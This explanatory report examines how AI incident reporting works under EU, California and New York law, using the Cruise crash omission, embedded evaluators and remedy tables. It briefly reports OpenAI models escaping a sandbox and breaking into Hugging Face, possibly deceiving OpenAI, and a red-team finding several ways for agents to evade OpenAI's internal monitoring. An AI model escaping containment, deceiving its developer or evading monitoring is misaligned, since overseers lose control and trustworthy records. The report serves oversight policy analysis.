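OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had disclosed such failures by late July, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. KQED adds that the silence of Google DeepMind, xAI and others doesn't show that they had none. Outsiders don't know which of these companies had searched their logs, which is the situation Dye described.

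### Reporting duties in the EU, California and New York

The EU and California already require developers of the most powerful models to report some incidents, and New York will too when its RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| | EU (AI Act, Article 55) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies must report | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | Death, injury or catastrophic harm from specified causes; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | The same events as in California |
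| Who receives the report | The European Commission's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| What the public sees | No duty to publish reports | Anonymised annual summaries from 2027 | Annual reports by the office |

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in more detail. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. It gives developers five days to report cybersecurity breaches and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

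California did not require a report on the Hugging Face break-in. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state considered the incident below the law's threshold. Because nobody was hurt, the incident could have qualified only under the law's clause on deception. Arnold and Llerena think the models may have deceived OpenAI, but doubt that the incident showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. The clause also excludes tests designed to elicit the deception. KQED takes this exclusion to cover OpenAI's test, but Arnold and Llerena argue that OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill rather than deception.

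OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) argues that this incident was reportable under EU law but that future ones may not be. One reason for doubt is that the duty to report applies to models a company has placed on the market, and OpenAI attributed most of the break-in to a model it had never released. OpenAI later filed a report about the German wiki as well, but the Commission wouldn't say when it arrived. Outsiders therefore can't check whether OpenAI reported without undue delay, which is the main requirement.

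These thresholds make the reports a poor basis for estimating a failure rate. Arnold and Llerena point out that if companies must report only deaths and massive damage, officials will mostly learn of events they would have heard about anyway. The state laws also require little more than a date and a short summary, so the reports won't include the number of test runs or conversations behind an incident. Illinois also uses California's definition, so the same kinds of failure can go unreported in all three states. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI asked California in August to expand the law.

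The EU has a second reporting duty, for high-risk systems such as hiring software, which account for much more of everyday AI use. The European Commission planned to apply it from August 2026 but has postponed it.

### Cruise's incomplete crash report

A company can also file a required report and still leave out the most important fact. When Cruise reported its October 2023 pedestrian crash to NHTSA, it did not mention that the car had dragged the woman while trying to pull over.

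Another driver had hit the woman first and thrown her into the car's path, so the most important failure was what the car did after the collision. Someone using the reports to count crashes would have counted this one correctly, but someone using them to study how the cars behaved after a collision would have missed that failure.

NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in a civil penalty in 2024. Later that year, Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay another $500,000 in an agreement with the Justice Department. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the suspension almost certainly cost the company far more than the fines.

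The penalties suggest that leaving out a serious fact can be expensive, but only if someone finds out. Cruise's crash happened on a city street, seriously injured someone and was recorded by the car's cameras. An AI agent that misbehaves in a company's own test may leave only a log that no one outside the company can read. If the chance of discovery were 2%, a $2 million fine would have an expected cost of $40,000, which is unlikely to worry a large developer.

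### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders are more likely to discover a company's failures if they have access to its logs. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

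OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Such access can expose gaps in a developer's monitoring, as an earlier METR project shows. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning training runs when the tests began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models, so it should detect more failures even if the models behave no worse.

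A developer's right to redact a report can keep readers from seeing important evidence. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That reason may have been justified, and the assessment was not about failures. But if a company did the same to a report on failures, readers would have to trust the evaluator's conclusion without seeing what supported it. They would still know that an outsider had seen the evidence, which they don't know for most system cards.

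The arrangements are also voluntary. A developer that agrees to them probably expects less embarrassment than one that refuses, so the companies with evaluators may not be typical.

### Which remedies change the reporting probability

A remedy can produce more reports without making a given failure more likely to be recorded. Suppose a developer's agents cause 100 security breaches during tests in one year, and its monitoring detects 20 of them. A law that covers only breaches causing injury might bring in no reports, while one that covers every breach the developer knows about could bring in 20. If better monitoring detected 60 breaches, the number of reports under the broader law would triple, even though the agents had not changed.

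| Remedy | Effect on the chance that a failure is recorded | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| General risk warnings in filings | None | The warnings describe possible failures, not actual ones |
| Shorter deadlines | Little | The same failures are reported sooner |
| Wider legal thresholds | Higher for failures the company knows about | Undetected failures stay out |
| Better monitoring and searches of old logs | Higher, because the company detects more | The company may still not publish |
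| Whistleblower and complaint channels | Higher where companies stay silent | Someone must notice the failure and come forward |
| Embedded evaluators | Higher within the agreed scope | Companies can redact the reports |
| Penalties for false reports | Higher, and reports are more complete | Someone must be able to discover the omission |

Monitoring and wider reporting thresholds work best together. A wide threshold alone would give a company a reason not to look for failures, and a company that only monitors may produce a record that nobody outside sees. Automated monitoring also has gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

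Channels that don't depend on the developer can fill some of these gaps. The EU has opened a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work in technology, according to Fortune (2026), and a separate complaint tool open to anyone. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes laws the state passed in September on independent AI audits and a register of auditors. Auditors could make reports more complete if they are allowed to read logs. Leading developers also have a private agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). It may help them avoid one another's mistakes, but it adds nothing to the public record.

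Making reporting less risky for developers should also help. In the English hospital study, reporting rates were higher where hospitals kept reports confidential and gave staff feedback on them. The Commission has taken a step in this direction by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. But confidentiality prevents outsiders from counting the reports. Regulators could reduce this problem by publishing totals for each type of failure, along with the number of runs or conversations that companies had checked.

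Reporting a larger share of failures helps in estimating the failure rate only if someone also measures that share. A developer could do this by staging breaches and counting how many its monitoring detects. If it detected 15 of 50 staged breaches, its detection rate would be about 30%, with a 95% range of 19% to 44%. If it also detected 20 real breaches, the estimated total would be about 67, with a range of 45 to 105 that doesn't account for chance variation in the count of 20. The estimate would be too low if real breaches were harder to detect than staged ones, so the people who built the monitoring should not design the staged breaches.
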